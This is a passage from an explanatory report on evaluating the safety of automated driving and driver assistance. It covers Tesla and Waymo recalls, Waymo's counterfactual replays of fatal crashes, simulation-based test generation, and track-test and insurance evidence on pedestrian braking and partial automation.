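*NHTSA claim concerning safety correlation of Tesla SW* (Morgan, 2019) quotes a message to a safety engineers' mailing list in which Peter Bishop, of the consultancy Adelard, interpreted the reanalysis as showing that Autosteer makes "little or no difference" to airbag deployments. That is a safer reading than either the 40 per cent fall or the 59 per cent rise. Insurance records also suggest a modest effect at most. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an American insurance research body, found 13 per cent fewer collision claims for Model S cars with Autopilot enabled, but no significant change in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property.

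NHTSA could have used a better design by requesting much the same data. Tesla had sold cars of the same models and years that never had Autopilot, and these could have been the comparison group in a difference-in-differences study of crash rates over the same months. By May 2018, NHTSA was calling its own analysis "cursory". When the reanalysis appeared in February 2019, the agency told Autocar it was reviewing the report "with interest".

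### Tesla's recall of December 2023

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States for an over-the-air update that gave Autopilot more prominent alerts and stricter checks on whether the driver was paying attention. The recall came during the NHTSA investigation that linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse. In April 2024, NHTSA closed that investigation and opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether a remedy is adequate. It cited crashes in cars that had received the update and its own tests of updated cars.

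Crashes after the update do not prove that it failed, because nobody expected better warnings to prevent every crash. To measure its effect, researchers would need to know how many miles people drove with Autopilot on before and after the update, and which cars had the full remedy. NHTSA noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. The most careful owners may have been the most likely to accept the stricter settings, so comparing them with other owners could exaggerate the benefit.

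The update could also change how much people use Autopilot. If drivers find the warnings annoying and switch the system off, there will be fewer crashes with Autopilot on, but the same people may crash while driving manually. Counting all crashes in updated cars, as NHTSA did for Autosteer, would include those manual crashes.

It would take years to tell from fatal crashes alone whether a software update had made the system safer. Suppose there were 13 fatal crashes before the update and 7 over the same number of miles afterwards. That would be a reduction of almost half, but even if the update had done nothing, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in four.

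### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for one and then drove around it while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month and describes it in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, Waymo traced the fault to a software release dated 20 August. Its cars are designed not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and it now treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as obstructing the bus, so they drove on. Waymo sent out a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 related traffic citations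 and no collisions.

Before-and-after comparisons can be hard to interpret even when a company says that one software release introduced a fault and another fixed it. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) dates the first of Atlanta's six incidents to May, three months before the release that Waymo blamed, so some incidents may have had a different cause. The November release meant to fix the fault also included other improvements to how the cars behave around school buses, so even a clear drop in violations would not show that Waymo had found the right fault.

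Waymo updated its fleet in stages, which in principle allowed a comparison between cars with the fix and cars without it. But the 12 citations had come at a rate of about one every four days, so the 12-day rollout would have produced only about three, divided between the two groups.

Austin has the best independent record because its school district has cameras on all 519 buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district complained of five violations after Waymo wrote on 5 November that the updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November. Later violations are stronger evidence. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists them on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, and gives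 a total of 24 for the school year. These later violations also came after Waymo had spent four hours in early December testing two cars around seven of the district's buses in a parking lot.

According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the violation on 12 January had a different cause from the one in the recall. The Waymo stopped correctly and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The incident provides little evidence about whether Waymo had repaired the August fault, but it is evidence against any claim that the whole service, including its remote staff, now stopped reliably for school buses.

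In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles and said that most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix, as reported in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The incident rate could still have fallen, but it can't be calculated from that majority alone, and NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Suppose there were 40 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix was complete, when the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and 60 afterwards. The earlier rate would be 2.2 per million miles. The rate would have fallen by about 80 per cent if the later 60 came from a full year and 150 million miles, but by only about a third if they came from the first four months and 40 million miles.

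Miles are also a poor measure of exposure here, because a car can break this law only when it encounters a stopped school bus. The best measure would be the share of those encounters in which the car illegally passed the bus. Waymo could calculate this from its recordings. Without that figure, outsiders can't check the company's statement, quoted in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), that the November updates had made its cars better than human drivers in this respect.

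An assistant chief of the Austin school police contrasted Waymo's repeated violations with the record of human drivers. The police issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds, and about 98 per cent of those who received one in the first semester did not receive a second. But the same software drives every Waymo in Austin, so it encounters far more school buses than any one person does and has many more chances to repeat a violation.

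Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. If so, the problem may now be much smaller. However, buses make few trips during the summer holidays, and the district can issue a citation only if a camera records the violation. The improvement might also be due to a later update or to better remote assistance. NHTSA's query is meant to establish what caused the incidents after the fix, which can't be determined by comparing counts from before and after 17 November.

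### Testing a fix before anyone dies

The school-bus incidents exposed a possible weakness in Waymo's fix within weeks, without anyone being hurt. Deaths would have taken far longer to reveal it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fix that halves the rate of some event, researchers need enough miles before the fix to record about 47 events, and the same number of miles after it. For an event that happens once per million miles, a fleet driving four million miles a week would need about 12 weeks on each side of the fix. For deaths at the average American rate, it would need more than 20 years on each side, and the company would have replaced the software many times by then.

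Feedback was similarly quick on Waymo's software changes for roadworks. After an earlier recall, the company changed its software to recognise motorway construction zones better and slow down in them, and it began returning to motorways on 25 June 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*. Less than five months later, in November, California barred its cars from the state's freeways after they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, which showed that the problem was not fully solved. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports a new recall over cars that drove in closed lanes, with no collisions in those events.

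Minor events may not predict deaths. Waymo argued in its recall report that a car passing a school bus could still detect and avoid children, because its sensors were working normally. If that is right, most violations carried little risk, and eliminating them would save few lives. The dangerous cases would be those in which the car also failed to detect a child, and a fix that keeps cars from passing school buses might not correct that failure.

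A fix can even make minor events rarer and serious ones more common. Suppose a company makes its cars less willing to brake for uncertain objects. Needless stops and minor rear-end collisions would fall within weeks, and the update would look like a success. If the cars also became slightly more likely to hit a pedestrian, the increase might not show up in the data for years.

Companies can also improve a count without improving the driving. A robotaxi service that kept its cars away from school routes at bus times, as Austin's school district asked Waymo to do, would receive fewer citations and put fewer children at risk. But its record would contain almost no evidence about how the cars behave when they meet a school bus.

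## Replaying human drivers' fatal crashes with an automated driver

Counterfactual simulation replays human drivers' crashes with an automated driver in place of one of the humans. Engineers can use it to judge a software release before it carries any passengers, instead of waiting a long time for enough deaths to judge it by. The result depends on how well they reconstructed the crash and what they assumed about everyone else on the road.

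### From a police file to a simulated drive

In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo applied the method to Chandler, Arizona, where the company already ran driverless taxis. They began with all 107 fatal crashes in the city from 2008 to 2017. Public agencies supplied files on 92 of them, and the researchers excluded one of these because the road had since changed too much. In the rest, they identified which of the first two parties to collide Waymo's software could replace. It could not replace a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or heavy lorry driver. They also excluded drivers on roads with limits above 45 mph, which were outside the software's operating domain, and on routes for which Waymo had no usable map. That left 72 crashes, with 91 drivers to replace.

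An outside engineering firm then worked out each vehicle's path and speed from police reports, photographs, witness statements and any data recorders in the cars. The firm did not know that Waymo would run the simulations or what they were for.

Scanlon and colleagues classed each driver as an initiator or a responder. The initiator first did something unexpected, such as turning left across oncoming traffic, and the responder had to react. These roles do not always match legal fault. There were 52 initiators and 39 responders, and the researchers replaced these 91 drivers one at a time.

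If Waymo's automated car had started where a speeding human driver's car had been, it would have kept to the speed limit, arrived later and missed the crash through timing alone. The researchers therefore adjusted its starting point so that the two vehicles would still meet if neither reacted. They started it far enough back that its sensors could not yet detect the other party, then let the software drive. They ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result.

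If a collision still occurred, the researchers used statistical models of past crashes to estimate the chance of a serious injury. For people in vehicles, they based the estimate on the change in speed at impact and the direction of the force. For pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, they based it mainly on the impact speed. They could then say whether the collision was less severe than the original, about the same or worse.

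### The results in Chandler

| Role that the software took | Simulations | Collision avoided | Collision less severe | Collision unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

The software never had to brake or swerve hard to avoid the 52 crashes as the initiator, which makes its perfect score less impressive. In 13 of the simulations, the human had run a red light and the software stopped. In others, it stayed in its lane where the human had drifted out, or waited for a gap before turning. A driver who reliably does these things would save many lives, but engineers can test whether their software stops at red lights without reconstructing a fatal crash. The sample is also small. A system that failed in one in 20 such crashes would still have about a 7 per cent chance of avoiding all 52.

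The responder results are more informative because the software had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided all ten collisions with pedestrians, nine of whom were crossing away from a crosswalk or against the traffic signal. Pedestrian crashes are important locally because Maricopa County, which includes Chandler, regularly ranks among the counties with the highest pedestrian death rates, according to Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021). In all three unchanged collisions, another vehicle hit the car from behind.

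In the four collisions that the software made less severe, a vehicle turned left in front of it, leaving too little time to stop. The reduction in severity varied widely. In one collision, the software cut its impact speed from 39 to 13 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury from 11 to 0.7 per cent. In another, it hit a motorcyclist at 35 mph instead of 43, and the risk fell only from 48 to 37 per cent.

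These percentages are risks of serious injury, not of death. The model gives the original version of the first of those two crashes a risk of only 11 per cent, although the crash killed someone. That does not necessarily make the model wrong, because a file of fatal crashes will include some moderate impacts that happened to kill a frail or unlucky person. The percentages are therefore better for comparing two versions of a crash than for counting lives saved.

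### Compared with an attentive driver

Every human responder in the Chandler files failed to avoid a collision. Many were probably distracted or drunk, and almost any substitute would do better, including another human. A fairer test would compare the automated driver with a competent person in the same position.

In the 2022 paper *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the software with a computer model of a sober driver whose eyes are always on the danger. The simulated driver's reaction time depends on how quickly the evidence of danger builds up, and the researchers fitted it to recordings of real drivers in crashes and near-crashes. After reacting, the simulated driver brakes hard and may also swerve.

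Leaving out the three collisions from behind, there were 36 crashes that a responder might have avoided. In 20 of them, the software had slowed or adjusted early enough that it never needed an emergency manoeuvre. The comparison covers the other 16:

| | Waymo's software | Attentive-driver model |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in estimated risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

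A difference of two collisions could easily be chance. The software also had a lower injury risk in all six crashes that the model failed to avoid, which is somewhat stronger evidence. Each involved a vehicle turning left across the model's path, and the software did better mainly because it reacted sooner. In three of the crashes, the model had not started to brake or swerve before impact.

But the model simulates only part of human driving. It takes over from Waymo's software at the moment of danger, at whatever speed the software was driving. In one crash, the original driver had been going slightly below the speed limit. The software drove at the limit, so the model started at a higher speed and its collision was slightly more dangerous than the real one. More often, the software's cautious driving helps the model. The study therefore compares emergency reactions, and cannot show how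 often an attentive person driving in their own way would have got into an emergency.

The model avoided 30 of the 36 crashes with the software's early caution and a person's reactions, while the software avoided 32. So most of the improvement over the original drivers came from obeying the rules and slowing down early, and only a little came from reacting faster than an alert person could.

### The crashes that human files omit

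Replays leave out the dangerous situations that people escaped, and even a low failure rate in those could cancel out most of the benefit. Suppose that human drivers face 1,000 dangerous situations and crash in 50 of them. An automated driver avoids 82 per cent of those 50 crashes, the same share as in Chandler, but crashes in 4 per cent of the situations that people handled safely:

| | Situations in which people crashed | Situations that people handled safely | Total |
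|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Crashes with human drivers | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Crashes with the automated driver | 9 | 38 | 47 |

The automated driver is hardly any safer overall, but anyone who replayed only the 50 crashes would report an 82 per cent reduction. The attentive-driver model does not solve this problem, because the researchers tested it on the same crashes.

An automated driver can also create danger where a person would not. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail in different ways from humans, and that people may misjudge what it will do or behave differently around it. Waymo looks for such failures with other methods, including hazard analysis and large-scale simulation of ordinary driving. Police files on human drivers would not have revealed the lost tracking history in Uber's software, or the misjudgement that led a Cruise car to drag a pedestrian.

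### How the simulator can mislead

In the Chandler simulations, the other party followed a fixed path and never reacted. Scanlon and colleagues consider this a cautious assumption, because real drivers often brake or swerve at the last moment. That is reasonable for the two vehicles that originally collided. But the police files contained little about the surrounding traffic, so the simulations mostly left it out, and when the automated car braked hard, there was usually no vehicle behind that could hit it.

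Leaving out other traffic may also have given the software a better view than the human driver had. Its map included buildings and trees, but not vehicles such as a lorry in the next lane that might have hidden a turning car. The researchers suggest that human responders failed to slow down early because they were inattentive, but accept that reconstruction errors could be another explanation. The omission matters most in the 20 crashes that the software avoided without an emergency manoeuvre, because it may have detected the danger sooner than anyone could have in the real crash.

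Some of the assumptions work against Waymo. For example, a driver turning left may misjudge the gap because the oncoming car is speeding. If that car had kept to the limit, the driver might have judged the gap correctly. The researchers made the two vehicles meet anyway, so the software had to respond to an emergency that its own driving might have prevented.

One alternative is to let all the other vehicles react when the automated car drives differently. In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis in Behaviorally Diverse Simulation* (2020), Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues did this by rewinding simulated collisions to just before the impact and changing how the automated car drove. If the car could now escape, they classed the collision as avoidable and worth an engineer's time. However, the other drivers in their simulator were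 programs that had learned to drive by trial and error, so they did not necessarily react as people would.

A further weakness is that simulations often assume that sensors work perfectly, as Volvo's did when it re-created the Tempe crash. Waymo's simulator was more realistic, with limits on the sensors' range and field of view and a delay before the software recognised an object, but it represented typical performance. Scanlon and colleagues say that future work should cover the full range of performance, including when perception is poor. Uber's software, which failed to avoid Herzberg in Tempe, might well have avoided her in a simulator that always labelled her correctly as a pedestrian.

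The reconstructions are also uncertain. *DEEPCRASHTEST* (Bashetty, Ben Amor and Fainekos, 2020), which tried using dashcam videos instead of police reports, notes that the reports vary a great deal and often lack detail about the moments before impact. At 45 mph, a car covers about 33 feet in half a second, so if a witness is wrong by half a second about when another car began to turn, a near miss can become a collision in the simulation, or the reverse. Waymo's software avoided some of the collisions at junctions by small margins. Running each simulation five times does not reduce this uncertainty, because all five runs start from the same reconstruction. It would be better to simulate many plausible versions of each crash and report how often the software avoids it, but the Chandler study did this only for uncertain traffic-light timings.

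Waymo had already described some of these limits in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*. Its researchers simulated what would have happened if the human operators of its test cars had not taken control. In 6.1 million miles of driving, they found 29 contacts that would probably have happened, in addition to 18 that did. They warned that such simulations can predict what could have happened but not exactly what would have. Some of the 29 might not have occurred, because the other driver would have reacted differently. Some apparent near misses might have been collisions if the other driver had been distracted.

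One of the 29 shows how much the result can depend on a judgement about the other driver. A car was coming the wrong way down Waymo's lane late at night. In the simulation, Waymo's car braked to a stop and the other car hit it at 29 mph. The researchers assumed that the other driver was too drunk or tired to react, which is plausible but impossible to check.

These simulations were easier than the ones in Chandler because Waymo had its own sensor recordings up to the moment the operator took over, and needed to simulate only the next few seconds. For the Chandler crashes, the researchers had to recreate the whole encounter, often from a police report several years old. The warnings in the earlier paper therefore apply more strongly to the Chandler results.

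Waymo also designed the simulator, wrote the driving software and assessed the results. Using an outside firm for the reconstructions was a good safeguard, and the researchers published their method in detail, but nobody outside the company can rerun the simulations with different assumptions. Engineers may also tune the software to the crashes used to test it. Waymo considers any crash it learns about for its permanent library of test scenarios, which is sensible engineering but makes those crashes less useful for later evaluations. In the earlier paper, the researchers avoided this problem by testing the software that had been running at the time. They explained that newer software had already benefited from those events, so its results could be misleading.

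### A forecast of one-third

Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby of IIHS, the insurer-funded research institute, were much less hopeful. In 2020, they estimated that self-driving cars might prevent only about a third of crashes. They examined more than 5,000 crashes from a national survey of the mid-2000s and sorted them by what the drivers had done wrong. They assumed, without running simulations, that automated cars would prevent the 24 per cent of crashes caused purely by failing to notice something and the further 10 per cent in which a driver was incapacitated, for instance by drink or sleep.

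The researchers did not assume that the cars would make better decisions than people. Speeding, illegal manoeuvres and other poor choices had played a part in about 40 per cent of the crashes, and the researchers reasoned that such choices would continue if companies built cars that drove as their passengers wanted. The forecast therefore depended on how companies designed the cars, although people often quote it without that condition.

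The IIHS method would count a red-light crash in Chandler as preventable if the driver had not noticed the light, but not if he had seen it and decided to go through. Waymo's software stops in both cases. It also does not speed, which prevents another large group of crashes that the forecast assumed would still happen.

The later road record is much closer to Waymo's simulations. IIHS's own study of the robotaxis found a reduction of 68 per cent, and Waymo's figures show a reduction of 82 per cent in injury crashes. This does not refute the 2020 forecast, because Waymo's cars do not take the risks the forecast assumed.

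IIHS estimated what share of all crashes would disappear if every vehicle in the country were automated, whereas the road record compares the crash rate of one company's cars, Waymo's, with that of human drivers on similar streets. Waymo's cars still share those streets with people who speed and run red lights, which should make a large reduction harder to achieve. But they drive mostly on slower city roads in places the company has chosen, and the IIHS survey covered a wider range of driving.

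For the same reason, the best figure from Chandler to compare with the road record is the 92 per cent for both roles combined (84 of 91 collisions avoided), rather than the 100 or 82 per cent for either role alone. A robotaxi in ordinary traffic will sometimes replace a driver who would have started a crash and sometimes one who would have had to respond. Waymo reports a 95 per cent reduction in crashes with serious injuries on the road. The agreement is encouraging, particularly because the road figure includes any crashes that the software caused. But the Chandler figure covers fatal crashes in a single suburb with the software of early 2021, while the road figure covers serious injuries in several cities with many later releases. The road record still contains too few deaths to check the prediction for deaths directly.

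### Making new tests from real crashes

Seventy-two crashes are too few to cover everything that could go wrong, so researchers have begun to use real crashes as starting points for new ones. The simplest way is to vary measurements from the real crashes, such as the cars' speeds. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) started with 143 video-recorded two-car crashes in China. Rear-end crashes were the most common type, and Zhou described them by the speeds of the two cars, the gap between them and how hard the front car braked. Varying these in small steps gave 60,480 versions. Baidu's Apollo driving software controlled the car behind.

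Running every version would take a long time, so Zhou used an adaptive search. It changes some of the numbers, checks whether the cars came closer to colliding, and usually continues from the more dangerous version. Occasionally it continues from a safer one to avoid exploring only one kind of crash. The search found about 97 per cent of the versions in which Apollo crashed, and more of the dangerous versions overall than random testing did.

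That result shows the search is efficient, but not how often Apollo would crash on the road. Each version counts equally, however rare it is in real traffic. Zhou also trimmed extreme values, so the front car never brakes harder than about 1.85 metres per second squared. The attentive-driver model in Waymo's study can brake more than four times as hard. The simulated road is straight and dry, in clear daylight with nothing blocking the view, because Zhou chose mostly common conditions. These conditions should also be the easiest for automated cars. About 28 per cent of the original crashes happened at night, and 22 per cent involved an obstructed view.

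Language models can handle a greater variety of crashes. *CrashAgent* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used models that interpret both text and images to turn NHTSA's crash reports into simulations. One part of the system reads the investigator's sketch, another builds the road, and a third chooses from 42 standard actions, such as changing lane or braking. The source files contain more than 32,000 crash diagrams with descriptions, far more than engineers could reconstruct by hand.

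The checks on CrashAgent include whether the simulation has the right number of roads, lanes and road users, and whether a collision happens. These checks are useful because such models are poor at counting lanes in a sketch. But the system fills in missing details, such as exact positions, by searching for values that make the right vehicles collide in the right order, so a simulation can match the sketch and still have the wrong speeds. Such a simulation would be a useful test case, but weak evidence about whether an automated driver would have prevented that particular crash.

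Realism also depends on what people do in the last few seconds before a crash. Many programs generate crashes by making another car drive aggressively at the one under test. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, found that in two earlier programs the other cars mostly kept accelerating until they hit something, whereas real drivers usually brake. Their system, CrashSim, starts with a recording of ordinary traffic, picks a conflict that could plausibly develop there, and finds a real crash of a similar kind. It then steers the simulated vehicles to follow a similar pattern and timing. Peng and colleagues used it to produce more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes.

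They checked individual crashes by comparing reaction times, braking and the point of impact with those in real ones. They also checked whether the whole collection had a realistic mix of crash types, using a measure called total variation distance. If pᵢ is the share of real crashes that are of type i, and qᵢ is the share of simulated ones, then:

Distance = ½ × the sum of |pᵢ − qᵢ| over all types

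Suppose that 40 per cent of real crashes are rear-end collisions and 60 per cent are of other types, while the simulated shares are 55 and 45. The distance between the two mixes is half the sum of the differences, 0.15 + 0.15, or 0.15. Identical mixes would give zero. CrashSim came closer to the real mix than the two earlier programs, partly because it uses national statistics on crash types to decide which conflicts to create. Comparing its output with crashes not used to build the system would be a harder test.

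A realistic mix of human crashes suits an engineer who wants to know which of today's crashes an automated driver would prevent, but it may not suit every purpose. Driverless cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers, so a company looking for its own system's faults would also need test cases based on the crashes and near misses of automated cars.

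## Track tests and driving simulators compared with the accident record

Replays of human drivers' crashes depend on computer models of sensors, brakes and other road users. On a test track, engineers can use the real car and replace only the pedestrian with a dummy. In a driving simulator, they put a real person in a simulated car. Unlike a fatal accident, both methods allow a planned comparison that others can repeat, but neither exposes anyone to real danger.

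### What a test holds constant

*Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019) describes a typical track test run by AAA, the American federation of motoring clubs. Engineers drove four popular saloons towards an adult dummy that a motorised platform moved across the road. They fixed the car's speed, the dummy's path and the lighting, stayed off the brake pedal, and repeated each run. In one test, a run counted only if the car stayed within 1 mph of the intended speed and 10 centimetres of the middle of its lane. Instruments recorded when the car warned the driver, when it braked, and how fast it was going if it hit the dummy.

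In daylight at 20 mph, the cars avoided an adult dummy in 40 per cent of runs. When a child-sized dummy came out from between two parked cars, they avoided it in only 11 per cent. Even in a track test, the cause of this difference is not fully clear, because the second test changed both the size of the dummy and how soon the car could detect it. Researchers could separate the two effects with more runs, which they cannot do with an accident.

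A driving simulator is more useful than a track test when the result depends on how a person reacts. Researchers can give a volunteer an emergency that would be too dangerous on a track, but the volunteer knows that nobody can be hurt and usually suspects that something is about to happen. Aust, Engström and Viström (2013) tested how much this matters in *Effects of forward collision warning and repeated event exposure on emergency braking*. Volunteers followed a car that braked suddenly, some with a collision warning and some without. The warning had no effect the first time but helped a great deal when the event was repeated, apparently because drivers had learned to respond to the warning itself. A study that averaged the repeated events would have shown a benefit that drivers would not get in their first real emergency.

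Simulators can also omit part of the emergency. Boeing tested 737 MAX pilots in a simulator without the alarms that a faulty sensor would set off.

| | Track test | Driving simulator | Fatal accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over conditions | High | High | None |
| Severity | Real braking, but a dummy and often modest speeds | No physical danger | Real deaths |
| Human behaviour | Robot or instructed driver | Volunteers who know they are safe | Real, but often poorly recorded |
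| Number of cases | Many runs of a few situations | Usually dozens of volunteers | Few for any one system |
| Exposure | Known, since every run counts | Known | Often unknown |
| Repeatability | High | High, although volunteers learn | None |
| Can the maker design for it? | Yes, if it knows the test | Yes, to some extent | Hardly, though it may control the data |

### Pedestrian braking in the dark

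AAA also tested its four cars at night, at 25 mph on a track without street lights, with their headlights on low beam. Each car made four runs, and none warned the driver or braked in any of them. If the cars could have stopped in time in a fifth of such encounters with pedestrians, the chance of their failing all 16 runs would have been about 3 per cent. The owners' manuals had warned that the systems might not detect pedestrians at night.

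The night result does not isolate the effect of darkness, because AAA ran its daytime tests at different speeds, 20 and 30 mph. At 30 mph in daylight, three of the four cars slowed by less than 5 mph on the first run. Repeated runs also do not make up for testing only four models, a small sample of the cars on sale.

Evidence from real crashes came three years later. Cicchino (2022), in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, compared cars of the same model with and without pedestrian braking, using cars from the 2017 to 2020 model years on which it was optional. She found 1,483 pedestrian crashes in police records from 18 states. Cars with the system had 24.0 crashes per 100,000 insured vehicle years, 42 per cent fewer than the 41.6 for cars without it. After she adjusted for the model, the state, the year, the headlights, and the driver's age and sex,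 the reduction was 27 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 14 to 38 per cent. The adjustment matters partly because Nissans in the study had a high crash rate and mostly lacked the system.

Insurance records do not show how much each car drove in the dark. For that, Cicchino used quasi-induced exposure, with cars that somebody had hit from behind as the measure of traffic. This analysis had 646 pedestrian crashes and 32,050 cars struck from behind, and gave an overall reduction of 25 per cent. The effect varied with the conditions:

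| Conditions | Change in odds of a pedestrian crash | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | −32% | −49% to −9% |
| Dawn, dusk, or dark with street lights | −33% | −56% to +1% |
| Dark without street lights | +32% | −25% to +133% |
| Car not turning | −34% | −49% to −13% |
| Car turning | +10% | −29% to +68% |

The estimate for unlit roads comes from only about 70 crashes and is compatible with either a useful reduction or a large increase, so it does not establish that the systems had no effect there. But the difference between unlit roads and daylight was statistically significant, and it agrees with AAA's night test. The result for turning cars also agrees with AAA's track test of a right turn towards a pedestrian, in which none of the four cars braked in any of five runs.

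Abrupt braking can bias quasi-induced exposure, but the results closely match those of the first analysis, which did not use rear-end crashes, so the bias here seems to have been small.

Buyers had chosen whether to pay for the system, so this was not strictly a natural experiment. But if people who bought pedestrian braking were simply more careful drivers, they should also have had fewer pedestrian crashes on dark roads and while turning. Cicchino found fewer crashes mainly in the conditions where the systems had some success on the track, so the technology is a better explanation than more careful driving by buyers.

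The overall figure of 27 per cent should not be applied to deaths. In 2020, unlit roads accounted for 14 per cent of American pedestrian crashes but 36 per cent of fatal ones, according to IIHS and HLDI's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022), which asked NHTSA to require pedestrian braking that works in the dark. A system that prevented a third of pedestrian crashes in lit conditions and none on unlit roads would prevent about 29 per cent of all pedestrian crashes but only 21 per cent of fatal ones. Even the lower figure may be too high, because fatal crashes also tend to happen at higher speeds. Cicchino's two methods gave reductions of 21 and 3 per cent in crashes that killed or seriously injured a pedestrian, and neither reduction was statistically significant.

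### What later tests have found

IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports tests of eight small SUVs in daylight and darkness. Most did worse in the dark, especially on low beam. A Volkswagen that relied on radar alone did about as well in the dark as in daylight, but it had been the worst of the eight in daylight. A Toyota with a camera and radar performed best on low beam, even when fitted with poor headlights. The test therefore showed that existing technology could work at night. Crash records could not yet have shown this, as IIHS noted that the better systems were too new to appear in Cicchino's data.

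For its *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), AAA repeated its night test with newer versions of the same four models. The cars avoided the dummy in 60 per cent of runs, up from none in 2019. This is strong evidence of progress at 25 mph but weaker evidence about deaths, since more than 60 per cent of the pedestrians killed in 2019 were on roads with limits of 40 mph or above. Someone would have to repeat Cicchino's study to find out whether newer cars also do better on unlit roads.

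The new tests also showed an unexpected weakness. When AAA dressed the dummy in the high-visibility clothing that road workers wear, some cars did better at night and others failed to detect it at all. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports a similar problem. Researchers can test for this on a track by changing the dummy's clothes, but they could hardly have discovered it from crash records alone, because they would need many night-time crashes with a reliable note of what each pedestrian was wearing.

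Track testing also produces far more data than it did in 2019. *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* analyses 5,894 trials of 212 vehicles from the 2018 to 2023 model years, run by day and night and at different speeds. Cicchino estimated the effect of lighting from only 646 crashes. But all the trials use an adult mannequin that is standing still or crossing, so more of them would not show what happens when a car turns.

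### Partial automation and the missing benefit

Partial automation is the insurance industry's usual name for Level 2 driver assistance. It combines adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, with lane centring. Both features seemed likely to prevent crashes. According to CleanTechnica (2024), adaptive cruise control is associated with longer following distances and less tailgating, and lane centring could in theory stop a car from drifting before a lane-departure system had to intervene.

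*Convenience or safety system?*, an IIHS study, looked for the benefit in crashes of BMWs and Nissans. BMWs with partial automation did not have significantly lower crash rates than those with lane-departure prevention alone. Nissan Rogues with the company's ProPILOT Assist did have lower rates than Rogues with simpler systems:

| Crash rate with ProPILOT Assist | Motorways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
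|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crashes, compared with automatic braking alone | −26% | −43% |
| Lane-departure crashes, compared with lane-departure prevention alone | −25% | −31% |

Cars with ProPILOT had a quarter fewer of these crashes on motorways, but the difference was even larger on slower roads, where drivers would seldom have used the system. Something else about those cars or their owners must therefore explain much of the gap. Headlights may be one factor, since they were generally better on the cars with ProPILOT, and the reduction in lane-departure crashes on motorways was larger in the dark, at 43 per cent.

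Pedestrian braking showed no benefit in the conditions where the systems had failed on the track, whereas the apparent benefit of ProPILOT was greatest where it was hardly in use. The study concludes that there is "no convincing evidence" that partial automation prevents crashes on real roads.

Insurance claims lead to a similar conclusion. According to eDriving, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) found 8 per cent fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles among Rogues with collision warning and automatic braking, but no further reduction from adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT. An earlier HLDI bulletin had suggested that ProPILOT might reduce losses by encouraging owners to use adaptive cruise control more. By 2024, the president of IIHS was describing partial automation as a convenience, like power windows or heated seats.

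These results don't rule out an effect from partial automation. If drivers used ProPILOT for 30 per cent of their motorway miles and it prevented a fifth of the crashes on those miles, the motorway crash rate would fall by 6 per cent. That would be very hard to detect among differences of 25 to 43 per cent that have other causes. The study proposes recording when the system is on.

Drivers may also cancel out the benefit by watching the road less once they trust the system. The system could then pass every track test and still prevent few crashes.

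### Waymo's staged conflicts

Tests of a Level 4 car have to cover the whole task of driving. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Kusano and colleagues describe how Waymo tests one part of that task, responding to emergencies that other road users cause. An example would be a car that pulls out of a side street too late for the Waymo car to avoid it by braking normally.

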